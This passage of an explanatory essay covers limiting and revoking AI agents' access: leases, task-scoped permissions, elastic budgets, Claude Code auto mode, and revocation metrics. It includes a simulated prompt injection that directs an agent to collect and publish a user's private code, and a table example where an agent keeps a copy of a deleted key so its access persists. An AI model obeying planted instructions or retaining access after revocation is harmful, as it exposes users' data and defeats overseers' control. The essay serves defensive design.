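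But an agent can do a lot in two and a half minutes, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also recommends limiting the number of operations. A credential limited to three payments can't be used for a fourth, even if the revocation arrives late.

### Leases and permissions for each task

With a lease, nobody has to remember to remove the access. But outside a test like CreepScope, the system has to determine when the need for access begins and ends.

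*Lingering Authority* describes Portico, which ends a programming agent's access when part of a task is finished. In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to one file and then to a related file. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, Portico grants access because the written task description permits it. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws access to the second file and rejects any later attempt to use the old grant.

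Portico rejected all ten such attempts in a controlled test. A comparison system that gave the same access at the same moments, but never withdrew it, allowed all ten. The two systems completed tasks equally well, so withdrawing access did not appear to hinder the work. But someone had to specify in advance which files the agent might need and what would count as finishing the task. This is feasible for a well-defined programming task but much harder for an agent that answers email.

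A system can instead predict which permissions each task needs when the task arrives. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, from September 2026, tested this in an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The study trained a small language model on 500 written tasks and tested it on another 100. The agent received a permission only if its department was allowed that permission and the model predicted that the task required it.

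Department limits alone removed 27.9% of access, weighted by risk, compared with granting all 15 permissions every time. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. The remaining access had an average weight of 4.85 out of 31, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary. But 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes those mistaken removals, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

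The study set its standard for practical use before the experiment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and average precision had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission in its main test, but it granted more unnecessary access than the small model. If 23% of tasks lacked a permission, an agent with 20 tasks a day would fail or ask for help four or five times a day.

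Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions caused other failures. When the study left out the model and relied on department limits, one rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. This blocked 28 of 90 data-analysis tasks, even though none of them needed to read uploaded files.

### Access that springs back

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026 as a compromise between broad standing access and constant requests. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful access uses more of it. The agent can see how much each kind of access uses and can return access early. Otherwise the access ends when the lease expires or the budget reaches zero.

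Leases are shorter for more powerful access. With the paper's example settings, an agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. In one simulated task, an agent repairing a program borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six minutes to fix it, then returns both. This uses 93 units of a 600-unit budget. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

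In another simulation, a planted message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes. The budget limits how much the agent can read, but it takes a separate rule against combining private data, untrusted content and an outside channel to stop it from publishing the code.

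The same rule would obstruct some legitimate work. A user who wanted to move private code into a public project would need the owner to approve an exception, and the agent would have to wait. An attacker could use up the budget to stop the agent from working. Parkinson and colleagues present the simulation as an example, not an experimental result, and chose its settings to illustrate the idea. They leave open whether agents would respond to the costs.

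Permission creep could also return through the baseline. If an agent borrows the same access often enough, the system suggests that the owner add it to the agent's permanent baseline. The system also suggests removing baseline access that goes unused, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a series of reasonable additions could still give the agent too much access.

Regular reviews can catch access that leases don't cover. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* that companies scan agents' permissions automatically, send an alert whenever someone changes them, and have people review the riskiest agents most often. AWS says that automation alone produces findings nobody acts on, and that people working alone review too rarely. This seems sensible, but AWS gives no figures for how much access such reviews remove.

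### Allow rules that come back

Claude Code's auto mode can reduce an agent's access, but only temporarily. It suspends very broad allow rules, which would let the agent bypass the mode's automatic check, but the rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches modes. On the command line, switching takes one keyboard shortcut.

Leaving auto mode restores every broad rule the user saved earlier, perhaps months ago and for another purpose. This can matter most when the check has just blocked something. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending private code to an outside service. A user who wants to go ahead has to run the command personally or leave the mode, which restores all those rules just to get one action through.

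Anthropic has a good reason to leave the file alone, since people may be annoyed if an update deletes their settings. It could still show users the suspended rules when they leave auto mode and ask which ones to keep. Broad rules had become common by June 2026, so many users probably have suspended ones in their files. An auditor would have to check both the file, which overstates what an agent can do now, and the current mode, which doesn't show what the agent could do after a single keystroke.

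### Do tight limits make people switch checks off?

If limits are too tight, an agent becomes less useful, and frustrated users may turn off the checks altogether, which could leave them with less protection than looser limits would have given. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If Google hadn't relented, Tasker's users might have made a similar choice by installing the app from outside Google's store.

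Gusto's engineers were avoiding prompts, however, and access can be limited without them. Portico withdrew access without reducing the number of completed tasks. At Gusto, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic says this didn't slow legitimate work. Anthropic also reports that, at companies that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes, though more productive engineers may be more likely to use it.

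The objection is therefore strongest against systems that often misjudge what a task needs. If an agent lacks a permission it needs in 23% of tasks, somebody has to intervene in those tasks, and users who approve nearly every request will soon restore much of the access. The objection is weaker against ending access after a task is finished, because the agent loses nothing it is using. Short leases make most sense for powerful access that an agent rarely needs, such as an administrator login. They are probably not worth the inconvenience for an agent that reads a calendar every morning.

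Neither the Portico tests nor the study of task-based permissions involved people who could turn the limits off. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams leases of different lengths, then recording how many tasks they complete and how often they disable the checks.

### Measuring whether access has ended

Three measures would show more than a count of deleted permissions:

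- **Time to revoke** is the time from the decision to withdraw access until the agent can no longer use it by any known route.
- **Share of access ended** is the proportion of the withdrawn abilities that no longer work after a fixed period, such as a day.
- **Rate of re-granting** is the proportion of those ended abilities that somebody restores within, say, three months.

Suppose the conference company tries to take back four abilities on the same morning in January.

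| Ability | What the company does | When it stops working | Restored by April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit shared files | Switches the agent to a read-only role | After 5 minutes | Yes |
| Read bank statements | Cuts the link to the bookkeeping agent | After 1 hour | No |
| Approve expenses | Changes the director's password | After 8 hours, when an open session expires | No |
| Publish to the website | Deletes the key from the shared file | It still works, because the agent kept a copy | Not applicable |

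The company's list of permissions would show that it had removed all four, but only three of the abilities (75%) have actually ended after a day. One of those three is later granted again, so by April only two of the four are still gone.

Revocation took about three hours on average for the three abilities that ended, but this average leaves out the website, where revocation failed. A company that reported only the average could appear to improve by failing more often on the difficult cases, so it should also report the failures.

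To find out whether an agent has lost an ability, the company has to test it, for example by having the agent try to change a harmless test page on the website. It should test the ability itself and not just the old permission, because another login may give the agent the same access. If the company can't run a test, it should record the result as unknown, as Zhu and Wang do.

The time to revoke also needs a clear starting point. Cyberhaven took nearly a day to discover that its browser extension had been compromised, then removed it within an hour. A company that measured only from the decision to revoke access would look fast even if it took months to notice the problem, so it should record the time to discovery separately.

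If a company often restores access it has removed, its staff may have needed that access, or somebody may have restored it out of habit. Checking whether the agent uses the restored access over the next month would help distinguish these. The company could also suspend access for a day before removing it, to see which work stops. If a speaker's name stays wrong on the website that day because nobody else remembers how to change it, the company needs to train someone before it removes the agent's access.
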